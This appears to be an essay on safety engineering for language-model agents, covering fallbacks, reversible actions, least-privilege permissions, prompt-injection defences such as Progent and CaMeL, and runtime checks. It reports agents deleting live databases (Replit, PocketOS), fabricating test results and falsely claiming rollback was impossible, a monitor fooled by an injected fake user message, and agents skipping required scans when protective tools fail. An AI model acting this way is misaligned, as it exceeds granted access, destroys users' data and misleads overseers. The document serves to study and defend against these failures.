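Suppose a billing agent has to refund 1,000 customers who paid twice, record each refund in the database and email each customer. The wrapper stops it after 400 refunds, when only 380 are in the database. Whoever takes over may pay the other 20 customers again because their refunds weren't recorded. Nobody has to do anything more after a robot arm stops, but someone has to sort out the unfinished refunds, which gets harder if customers start complaining to their banks.

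A lost message can cause the same problem even if the agent is never stopped. The payment company makes a refund, the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, and the agent requests the refund again. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) tests agents with faults of this kind, including dropped responses, retries and interrupted sessions that resume later. One protection is idempotency, which means that repeating a request has no further effect. If every refund carries a unique number, the payment company can recognize the second request as a repeat and ignore it. But the payment company's interface has to support this, and the agent's developers may not control that interface.

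Few designs address such problems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep long-term memory, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back changes. It also warns that restarted agents may repeat actions that have already taken effect.

A fallback controller for this agent is usually a person, because a program can freeze the payment account but cannot identify which 20 refunds are missing from the records. So the fallback's failure probability f depends on whether someone competent is available and whether the logs are good enough to reconstruct what happened.

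### Deleted databases

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a service that builds software from written instructions, deleted the live database of a project run by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent did this during a code freeze, after being told repeatedly not to change anything, and also produced fake data and false test results. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the agent said a rollback would not work, but Lemkin then recovered the data himself.

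The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's own documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. The agent's false report delayed its use, much as Cruise's car pulled over because it had misjudged the collision. A company should therefore check the state of the system in the logs and the database, and should not rely on the agent's description when deciding whether to attempt a recovery. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation between development and live databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

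A case from April 2026 is better documented because the hosting company published its own explanation. PocketOS makes software for car rental firms. Its agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy for testing changes. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent had a problem with its login details and tried to solve it on its own. It found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete the live database's storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reports that the deletion took nine seconds.

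Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account of the incident. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offered narrower ones. Deletions made through Railway's web page could be undone for 48 hours, but a deletion through the older programming interface took effect at once and made the backups appear to be gone. Early reports described months of lost data, but Railway later recovered the database, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* confirms. Railway also applied the 48-hour delay to every method of deletion.

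PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the agent had two sets of rules, Cursor's general instructions and the project's own, and that "Both safeguards failed simultaneously." Both were text for the same model to follow, so anything that made the model disregard one was likely to make it disregard the other. In the beta-factor model, β was close to 1. A delay enforced by Railway's servers would not have depended on the model following instructions.

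Luck played a part in Railway's recovery of PocketOS's data, and PocketOS staff at first believed the backups were gone. Antipov (2026), in the Russian-language *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports a later case in which an agent using Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data.

These are individual cases that attracted attention, so we can't estimate a failure rate from them. They do show that a fallback that starts after the call is too late unless someone has already made the call reversible.

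### An agent that looks for another way

Multiplying failure probabilities assumes that errors hit gaps in the wrapper by chance. A worn brake does not become more likely to fail because an engineer has installed a second one. But evaluators have found that language-model agents can sometimes recognise tests, reason about how they are monitored and work around restrictions that block their task.

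This changes the meaning of s, the probability that the wrapper lets a dangerous proposal through. Suppose the wrapper misses one in 10,000 dangerous commands chosen at random. If the agent tries 100 different commands after the wrapper rejects the first, the chance that one gets through is about 1%. An agent that uses the rejections to work out what the wrapper checks can do much better than random attempts. It doesn't have to want to escape. The PocketOS agent, for example, met an obstacle and found a token that let it past.

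Engineers can respond by limiting the number of attempts. When Baheri and Wei tested language models, their filter rejected forbidden calls and prompted the model again, but ended the session at the fourth rejection in a row. Engineers can also use worst-case arguments instead of multiplying probabilities. Baheri and Wei's bound and the Simplex proof both hold even for a controller that deliberately seeks harm. But they cover only the actions and outcomes in the engineers' model, so neither guarantee applies if an agent finds a route nobody listed.

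### Can people engineer AI like other hazardous machines?

The LessWrong commenter who proposed stateless AI services thinks the answer is yes. Any part of a machine can fail, so engineers measure how often each one does and add redundancy until the whole machine meets its reliability target. The commenter's example is Tesla's Cybertruck, which has two front steering motors with separate controllers, network links and power supplies. A learned model is another part with a measurable failure rate. The commenter argues that engineers of ordinary competence would not let a model with authority over a real machine rewrite itself or receive unfiltered messages.

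The comment was a reply to David Manheim's *AI Is Not Software* (2024), which argued that thinking of language models as software confuses most debates about them. In the discussion, Manheim grants that similar methods of analysis apply, but notes that they apply equally to factories and building sites, which include human workers as components. Manufacturers measure and reduce the variation in what workers do without anyone concluding that a worker is the same kind of thing as a motor. He argues that AI also has its own failure modes, and that engineers who treat it as ordinary software have to keep adding to their understanding of it. He adds that a system may constrain an AI without controlling it.

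Another participant said that calling an AI "software" is like calling a person "chemistry", which is true but rarely helps explain what the person does. Manheim adopted the comparison in a follow-up, *Technologies and Terminology*, and conceded that he had misstated his first argument.

The two sides agree on more than the title suggests, and their remaining disagreement depends on the task. Constraint is enough for the robot arm, because the dangerous motions are easy to list and a badly stacked box does little harm. It is not enough for the billing agent, because a wrapper that allows refunds also allows refunds to the wrong people. The company needs that agent to choose well among permitted actions, which is what Manheim means by the missing control.

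Manheim also doubted that companies were building these systems as carefully as the commenter supposed. The commenter asked for an example of an AI with real authority whose designers had used it sloppily. The commenter had production machinery in mind, so the deleted databases don't fully answer that request. Still, an agent that could reach a token for a company's entire account had plenty of authority, and nobody had designed the limits on it. Manheim's weaker point was that people react badly to narrow control and human-like systems might too. The commenter called this anthropomorphic, and an agent can get around a restriction without resenting it.

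Researchers disagree along similar lines. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adopts the Simplex architecture for physical machines to limit a learned controller's authority. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes the same architecture as relevant to language-model agents but treats how to adapt it as an open question. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for industrial advice from language models, uses an independent evaluator to judge each proposed action and states that it does not inherit the guarantees of a verified design.

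Three robotics researchers have tried to work out how much transfers. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, define the permitted actions in state s as

A_safe(s) = {a : f(s, a, ξ) is in S_safe for every disturbance ξ}

which is the Simplex switching condition applied to a conversation. They argue that people should judge a system by its whole course of interaction, since a chat can go wrong through many small steps. They also want a wrapper, which they call an observer, and a simpler fallback.

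But in a conversation nobody knows f or S_safe exactly, so both have to be estimated. In one of the paper's examples, the observer scores a user's frustration at 0.82 and the empathy of a proposed reply at 0.21, below the required 0.50, so it rejects the reply and requests another. The empathy score serves the same purpose as the distance in metres did for the car, but it comes from a program's interpretation of a sentence, and a wrong interpretation could let a bad reply through unnoticed.

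Ramnauth and colleagues used this design in robots that made small talk, coached autistic adults at home and helped upset schoolchildren calm down. In the homes, the robot skipped a session if its sensors suggested that several people were already talking. Not acting was often its most important safety behaviour, and it could safely do nothing because a missed lesson does no harm. They claim no absolute guarantee and do not present the deployments as proof that the method beats alternatives. Theirs is the most convincing position in the dispute. Developers can still separate capability from authority and plan a fallback when they use language models, but the proof no longer applies because it needs a known f and a known safe set.

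### Where agents are easier than cars

The wrapper on a car approaching an obstacle at 20 m/s has a fraction of a second to decide, while a refund can usually wait an hour. Software can also hold back the effects of an action that the agent treats as complete. Cordon writes the agent's local changes to a private copy of the files and queues its outgoing messages. If the completed task passes its checks, Cordon applies the changes and sends the messages. Otherwise it discards them. The median rollback took about four milliseconds.

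The company can also rehearse the billing repair on a copy of the database, compare every balance before and after, and restore the copy for another attempt. Waymo cannot restore a San Francisco junction to how it was at noon on 20 December and drive through it again. Testers could repeat the repair thousands of times from the same starting point, though the 3/n rule would then apply only to that one fault.

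*POLAR* (2026) takes a definition from classical planning, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state before it. Much of the billing agent's work meets this definition, if the company prepares for it:

| Action | What the company can do beforehand | What remains after a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Change the code | Test it separately and keep the old version | Any charges made while the new version ran |
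| Update the database | Try it on a copy and take a snapshot | Decisions that people or programs made from the wrong data |
| Issue a refund | Hold it for review and give it a unique number | A second transaction, and perhaps an angry customer |
| Email a customer | Hold the draft for review | The first email, which a correction can only follow |

When nothing can restore the earlier state, a second action may compensate for the first. Database engineers call a series of steps with prepared compensations a saga. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires a compensation for each action with outside effects, but concedes that some actions have none and that compensation is hard when several agents work at once. Suppose the billing agent wrongly lowers a price and another agent sends 50 invoices at that price before anyone notices. Restoring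 the price does not correct the invoices.

Stored copies and delays also have to cover every route by which an agent can make destructive changes. Abdelwahab says Railway's own agent stages such changes for the user to review. But *Incident Report*, an unverified complaint by murphycrews on Railway's forum, describes that agent overwriting a user's working storage credentials, starting a deployment without confirmation, and then asking the user for the old credentials.

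A delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the delay ends. PocketOS's missing database was obvious at once, so 48 hours would have been enough. A billing repair that undercharges one customer in a hundred might go unnoticed until the quarterly accounts. Even a complete recovery doesn't undo the disruption caused while the data was missing. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that some of PocketOS's clients could not find records for people who had arrived to collect their cars.

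## Bounded designs for language-model agents

PocketOS's agent needed access only to a test environment, but it found a token that could delete the live database. Under the rule of least privilege, a component gets only the permissions its current task needs, so the agent would not have had access to that token. The rule limits an agent's authority without relying on its judgement, but somebody still has to work out which permissions each task needs.

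### Least privilege for tool calls

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the rule at five levels. The billing agent, for example, should have a tool for refunds but none for deleting databases. It should be able to use the refund tool only at the steps that require refunds, and only for the accounts and amounts involved. The database should return payment dates and amounts but not card numbers. If the agent passes part of the job to a second agent, the second agent should get only the permissions that part requires.

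Common frameworks for building agents cover little of this by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of such frameworks, which let developers choose an agent's tools but did not check each call unless developers added the check themselves. Without that check, an agent with a refund tool could refund any account. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into misusing its legitimate authority.

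Agents do not reliably limit themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

### Progent and permissions that change during a task

A fixed list of permissions works badly when the agent learns what the task involves only as it works. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to do whatever a certain email says. The email says to summarize the user's recent messages and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. One of those messages contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address.

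Progent keeps a policy, which is a list of permitted tools and permitted values for their arguments, and blocks every call that matches no rule. A language model writes the policy and proposes changes to it. The task then runs as follows:

1. The first policy comes from the user's request alone, so it permits only a search for that one email.
2. The email mentions a summary and a Slack post. The model proposes three more tools, for reading messages, looking up the user's Slack name and posting. These add permissions, so they need approval.
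3. The agent looks up the Slack name. The model proposes restricting posts to that name, and Progent applies the restriction automatically.
4. The agent reads the 20 latest messages, including the attacker's. If the attack also fools the model that writes the policy, it may propose a tool for sending email. This is another addition, and the approver can refuse it.
5. If the agent tries to forward the inbox anyway, Progent blocks the call and returns an error. The agent can then post the summary as planned.

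Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P permits. A change from P to P′ takes effect without approval only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent tests this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver searches for a call that the new policy permits and the old one does not. The agent's permissions therefore cannot grow without somebody's approval, even if an attacker's text has fooled both models. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement.

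The guarantee covers which calls the agent makes, but not everything it writes in them. In the example, the policy allows any text in a post to the right Slack name, so the attacker's message could still put a false statement in the summary.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it. These tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted more attacks by itself, but Progent reduced the attack success rate further, from 6.8% to 0.5%.

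In the main tests, Progent automatically approved every addition to the policy. Shi and colleagues intended this as a worst case, a user who clicks "yes" to everything. Automatic approval also meant that the formal guarantee did not apply, and that the low attack success rate depended on the policy model not proposing harmful additions. When a person reviewed the first policy and every addition, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

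The full guarantee therefore requires a person to approve each addition to the policy. Only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo were additions, but at that rate, a company whose agents do 1,000 tasks a day with ten policy changes per task would need 600 approvals a day, or ten hours of work at a minute each. People who approve that many requests will probably start to approve some without reading them. Refusing all additions automatically avoids the work, but the agent in the example could then never finish its task.

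*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies, which are easy to get wrong when people write them by hand. It also warns that hostile text in a tool's output could lead Progent to loosen a policy. The solver's check answers the second objection if the approver refuses the change.

### Working out which permissions a task needs

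Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, try to avoid handwritten policies by calculating the smallest set of permissions for a task. They arrange permissions in a hierarchy, so that permission to manage a calendar includes permission to read it, and then solve an optimisation problem. In its simplest form, each permission p has a cost c_p, which is higher for more dangerous permissions, and x_p is 1 if the agent receives it and 0 if not. The program minimises

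Σ c_p x_p

on the condition that the granted permissions cover every call the task requires.

There may be no single smallest set of permissions for a task. Suppose an agent needs the address of a meeting, which appears both in the user's calendar and in a confirmation email. Permission to read either one is enough, but neither permission includes the other. Which one the agent gets then depends on the weights someone assigned to them. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether its optimum is unique, and that ToolPrivBench, a benchmark for excessive privileges, discards scenarios in which it is unclear which tool has less privilege. Results from such benchmarks therefore describe the easier cases.

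MiniScope also depends on correctly identifying which calls the task requires. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) summarises a study of how well coding agents predict this for their own work, titled *Do coding agents understand least-privilege authorization?* Leading models left out permissions that the work required and granted others that were sensitive or never used. For example, an agent asked to run tests might forget that the tests write temporary files, yet request access to a folder of passwords. Telling the agent to be more cautious would not correct both errors, because the agent would then leave out even more of the permissions it needs.

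CapScope, the design in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), predicts which permissions a coding agent will need and sets an upper limit on them before the agent has read any project files or received any tool output. An instruction hidden in a file therefore comes too late to raise the limit, which also applies to any helper agents. But if the predicted limit is too generous, an attacker can still use the extra permissions, and if it is too strict, the work stops until somebody raises it.

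Permissions should also end when the agent no longer needs them. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call correctly from maintaining least privilege for as long as a permission lasts. Suppose an agent needs permission to publish software for two minutes of a two-hour session but keeps it throughout. Every call it makes may be properly authorised, but for 98% of the session it has a dangerous permission that it does not need.

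### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

Another way to stop injected instructions is to keep them from the model that makes the plan. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, does this by dividing the work between two language models and an ordinary program. Shi and colleagues write that CaMeL derives the order of steps and the flow of data from the user's trusted request, so untrusted data cannot change the steps.

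Suppose a user writes, "Send Dana the address for Friday's meeting. It's in Omar's last email." Omar's email contains the address, but an attacker has added an instruction to forward the inbox.

| Part | Text it sees | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Planning model | The user's request | Write a short program of tool calls |
| Quarantined model | Omar's email and the question "What is the address?" | Return an answer, but use no tools |
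| Interpreter, which is ordinary software | The program, the data and a record of where each item came from | Run the tools, if the security rules permit each call |

The planning model writes a program with four steps: find Omar's last email, extract the address, look up Dana in the contacts, and send her the address. The interpreter runs the search and gives the email to the quarantined model. The attacker's instruction may affect that model's output, but the model has no tool for forwarding anything. The program uses whatever the model returns as the address. The interpreter labels this value as coming from Omar's email and checks the rules before sending it. Dana's email address came from the user's contacts, so the call can go ahead.

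The attacker therefore cannot add a step to the plan. But a false value can still get through, as with any narrow interface, and Dana might go to the wrong place. The labels matter more if the recipient also comes from an email. A rule could then require the user to confirm before the interpreter sends anything to a recipient that an outsider supplied.

CaMeL's separation makes it less flexible. In the example from Progent, the user wanted the agent to do whatever an email said, so a planning model that cannot read the email would be unable to write the program. Progent lets such a task continue if somebody approves the new permissions, but this gives the attacker a chance to fool the approver. Shi and colleagues also point out that CaMeL requires changes inside the agent and reduces the number of tasks the agent completes, whereas Progent fits between an existing agent and its tools.

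Simpler designs give up even more flexibility. An agent that sorts customer requests could choose one action from a fixed list and never read the result. It would be very hard to hijack through a tool's output, but it could do little more than an automated phone menu.

### Permissions that are harmful only together

Suppose a company's purchasing agent can add suppliers to a list, and its accounts agent can pay any supplier on the list. If the purchasing agent believes a false invoice and adds a fake supplier, the accounts agent may pay that supplier. A check on either agent alone would find nothing wrong with its permissions, because they are normal for its job.

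Parisel's *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) addresses this problem while a company is designing its agents. It analyses how permissions held by several agents may combine across departments and security boundaries. According to Zabolotnii, Parisel argues that least privilege is not enough when agents can combine permissions, approve each other's requests and amplify each other's authority. The company can use this analysis to find where it needs human approval, a check during operation or a different division of work.

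Agents that can influence each other should not together hold every permission in a harmful combination, such as adding a supplier and paying one, unless some outside check stands between them. With 40 permissions, there are 780 possible pairs and 9,880 possible groups of three, so engineers would need software to search for the dangerous ones.

It is hard to know which combinations are harmful and which agents can influence each other. Two agents with no direct connection may still read the same mailbox, where a note left by one can change what the other does. Companies have long faced the same problem with employees, and commonly require one person to request a payment and another to approve it. This works less well if copies of one language model fill both roles, because the same false invoice would deceive both.

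Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* describes a design that sets each agent's permissions task by task. An agent's role sets the maximum, a classifier estimates what the current task requires, and company policy forbids certain combinations of permissions. Noyan argues for withholding credentials because an agent cannot misuse one it does not have, however well it reasons. The classifier can make mistakes, but the maximum and the forbidden combinations limit the permissions an agent can gain from a mistake.

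### Checks that a good score cannot override

Even a permitted call may no longer have good reasons behind it. The billing agent's refund might be within its limits, for example, but rest on payment records that have changed since the agent read them. Zabolotnii proposes a Runtime Assurance Contract, a set of rules that determines what an agent may do as the evidence changes. Before each action with serious consequences, mandatory checks called gates have to establish that:

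- the action is within the agent's limits, or a person has approved it;
- the information behind it is up to date;
- the records are complete and come from a valid source;
- the component is approved for this kind of task;
- a qualified reviewer can respond in time, if the action requires review;
- no earlier failure remains unresolved.

Each gate returns pass, fail or unknown. The action goes ahead only if every applicable gate returns a pass, so an unknown result blocks it just as a failure does. For example, if an agent prepares a medication order from an outdated list of the patient's drugs, the information check fails and the agent has to fetch a new list. The order then goes to a clinician for approval. High confidence in the agent's other work can't replace either step.

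The alternative is to combine the warning signs into a single risk score. If mᵢ is the strength of a warning and wᵢ its weight, such a rule permits the action when

Σ wᵢmᵢ < τ

where τ is the threshold. Zabolotnii found an example in one vendor's documentation, with weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6. A message with an 85% probability of being an improper request for login details scores only 0.45 × 0.85 ≈ 0.38, so it gets through if the other two warnings are absent.

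Zabolotnii compared the two rules on 174 synthetic cases in which a coding agent proposes to change a file. Half contained a planted violation, such as a disguised password or a link that leads outside the permitted folder. The correct response was to block 63 of these and send the other 24 to a reviewer. With the vendor's example settings, the score rule admitted 56 of the 63 and all 24 that needed review. The strict rule admitted seven of the 24 in its first run. It admitted no violations only after Zabolotnii used the same cases to improve its detectors.

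The difference between the rules depended entirely on the score rule's weights and threshold. When Zabolotnii chose the best values in hindsight, the score rule made the same decision as the strict rule in every case. If each warning is either 0 or 1, a single warning adds its full weight to the score, so any one warning blocks the action as long as the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. If the threshold is higher than a warning's weight, a violation that sets off only that warning gets through. A company can therefore use a score safely in this setting only if it works like a list of mandatory checks.

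Neither rule can block a violation that no detector flags. To measure this, Zabolotnii had GPT-5.5 write 124 more cases without access to the detectors or the earlier cases. The strict rule and the tuned score rule each admitted 35 of the 79 violations. Two of the 35 resulted from a fault in the test setup, 11 involved placeholder passwords that the scanner ignores by design, and six were outside what the detectors were supposed to cover. The remaining 16 were real misses among 62 violations, or 26%. They included passwords split across several lines and settings that silently disabled tests.

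These cases are not a random sample of what coding agents do, so 26% is not an estimate of s, the probability that the wrapper lets a dangerous proposal through. But it is far higher than the one in 10,000 assumed for the robot arm's wrapper. The strict rule refused only two of 87 legitimate changes in the original set and one of 45 in the blind set. In another synthetic test, on approving changes to shared code, a separately written approval system with the same features made the same decisions as the contract on all 72 attempts. The evidence therefore supports mandatory checks in general but shows no advantage for this framework.

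The text that a learned monitor reads can also influence the risk scores it gives. Zabolotnii cites a research system that halted any tool call scoring 3 or more out of 10 until a person decided whether to allow it. A harmful action normally scored 8.1 on average, but only 3.7 after testers inserted a fake message from the user, and the monitor failed to halt it in 12 of the 30 runs. The contract therefore lets a learned component supply evidence but never grant permission.

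### What a software agent can fall back to

When a check fails, the wrapper needs something to do other than block the same call forever. Zabolotnii's contract allows the agent to retry, switch to another component, defer the action, hand over to a person or stop. It also limits the number of retries. For the billing agent, the main options are:

| Fallback | What it requires | What can still go wrong |
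|---|---|---|
| Defer the action | A task that can wait | The information goes out of date, or customers lose patience |
| Switch to read-only mode | Permissions that the wrapper can withdraw at once | The repair stops halfway, and the agent can still read private data |
| Undo the last steps | A saved copy or a prepared correction | Other people or programs have already acted on the mistake |
| Hand over to a person | Somebody qualified, with time and good records | Requests pile up, or the person approves them carelessly |

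Read-only mode removes an agent's authority to make changes but keeps much of its usefulness. The agent can keep looking for the fault and suggest a repair, but a person has to carry it out. *ADMITBench* defines a similar level for industrial advice, where the model may explain, recommend checks and suggest calling for help but may not give direct instructions to the plant. At higher levels, the model may propose limited corrections. Its authority can shrink during an episode if the evidence gets worse, but cannot grow merely because the model claims to need more.

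*ADMITBench* also counts "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as correct answers when the evidence is poor or the model lacks authority. A model can pass if it misidentifies a fault but recommends waiting for a better measurement, and it fails if it recommends a forbidden action, even if it identified the fault correctly. This is a sensible way to score fallbacks because a benchmark that counted only completed tasks would reward agents for acting when they should wait.

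Handing an action to a person works only if someone is available. Under Zabolotnii's contract, an action that needs review must wait or stop if no qualified reviewer can respond by the deadline. An approval also applies only to the exact version of the action and information that the reviewer saw. If the billing agent gets approval for 400 refunds and then recalculates the amounts, it needs a new approval. Zabolotnii checked these rules on 18 handwritten sequences of events. A version that accepted old approvals and checks after such changes got 13 right, and one that assumed a reviewer was always available got 16. The full contract got all 18, as expected, because Zabolotnii wrote the sequences to test whether the program followed the contract's rules.

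The person who takes over also has to find out what the agent has already done. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a system in which the agent proposes actions and the surrounding application authorises and records them. The logs can be replayed to diagnose a failure. According to the paper, the system offers no formal guarantee of safety. Still, a log written by the application is much better evidence than the agent's own account, as the Replit case showed.

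### Fallbacks in conversation

Ramnauth and colleagues call the design behind their talking robots the Grounded Observer. When the observer rejects a reply, it sends the language model the rule that the reply broke and prompts it for another. Designers can limit the number of attempts, after which the robot uses a prepared response.

Each rule has a tolerance. Suppose a reply needs an empathy score of 0.50 and gets 0.47. With a tolerance of 0.05, the observer accepts it and may suggest a little more empathy next time. With a tolerance of 0.01, it rejects the reply. Designers can therefore set a small tolerance for rules about harmful content and a larger one for rules about style.

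The first application was small talk. Even when the researchers told language models to chat casually, the models drifted towards giving facts and offering help. The observer checked replies for length, tone, excessive detail and changes of subject. Ramnauth and colleagues report that these checks kept the conversation casual when a carefully written prompt had not. Asking for new replies caused short delays, which some people took for thoughtful pauses.

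The robot that coached autistic adults worked in their homes for weeks without a researcher present. Besides the rules on speech, it had ordinary watchdog programs that checked whether the camera, microphone and files were working. The robot needed these checks because it decided whether to start a session partly from camera and microphone input. If background noise or a blocked camera made that input unreliable, the rules about when to speak could fail without anyone noticing.

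In the school, the robot worked for a month in a room where upset children went to calm down. Each activity had its own observer, and a higher-level observer chose between activities. If a child became fixated on one subject, the robot could interrupt and switch from conversation to a breathing exercise. If the child kept refusing to talk, the robot could stop asking. This resembles a Simplex design with several fallback controllers, except that the switching rule relied on an estimate of the child's state.

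Silence was a safe fallback for these robots but would be a bad one for a mental-health service. Ramnauth and colleagues imagine a user who says that nobody would care if they disappeared. A polite suggestion to get some rest might pass every check on tone, yet leave the user closer to a crisis. The researchers propose that the observer use a model to predict how the user might reply over the next several turns, and start a crisis procedure if the conversation seems to be becoming dangerous. The deployed robots did not have this feature.

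### Recovery that keeps the protections in place

An agent can also create its own fallback, which may be less safe than the original plan. Suppose an agent has to scan a report for private information before uploading it, and the scanner stops working. The agent may find another upload tool and send the report unscanned. *The Detour Is the Danger* tested how often this happens, using seven language models on tasks with files, uploads and databases. When the researchers made the protective tools fail, the agents went on without the required protection in 41 of 249 runs. Random failures had this effect in 9 of 247 runs. The agents still completed the task in 39 of these 50 runs, so someone who checked only whether the task was completed would have missed the problem in those 39.

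An attacker can cause this without giving the agent a malicious instruction. If several programs share a scanner's rate limit, an attacker who controls one of them can use up the allowance and leave the agent to improvise without the scanner. Telling the agent that a check has failed does not reliably stop it from acting. In a further test, agents continued with unprotected actions in 68 runs after a verification tool returned a genuine negative result.

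ARGUS, the paper's remedy, attaches protections to effects rather than to steps in a plan. It requires every report to be scanned before leaving the company, whichever tool sends it. The agent may look for another scanner but may not skip the scan. ARGUS can first test a proposed recovery plan on copies of the files, and it rejects a plan that modifies a file before backing it up. It checks the conditions again immediately before each real action, because the file or the agent's permission may have changed since the test.

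The researchers compared three arrangements in 864 runs. The agents lost a required protection 97 times without ARGUS's checks and never in the 576 runs with them. By the 3/n rule, this puts the failure rate with the checks below about 0.5% for tasks of this kind.

The number of tasks lost to blocking depended on the feedback ARGUS gave the agent. When the protective tools failed and ARGUS only blocked unsafe actions, an agent using GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 tasks. When ARGUS also explained which protection was missing and how to restore it, the agent safely finished 21 of 33. DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. DeepSeek V4 Pro finished nearly every task even with blocking alone, and Qwen Plus improved only slightly. Guidance can therefore recover many of the tasks lost to blocking, but not for every model. The agents had the same recovery tools both times, so the improvement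 came from better information.

Permission can also expire while an agent is recovering. In 112 scripted tests, the agent's permission was withdrawn or changed after ARGUS approved a recovery plan, or the service that confirmed permissions became unavailable. The basic version of ARGUS let all 112 actions through. A version that checked the current permission with the host system before each action stopped all of them and still completed the recovery in all 16 cases where the permission remained valid.

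ARGUS's protection depends on every sensitive action passing through it. It does not cover a tool that the engineers forgot to register, or a file that changes between the final check and the action. A multi-step recovery can also fail partway through. ARGUS then stops the remaining steps and reports which steps the agent has completed.
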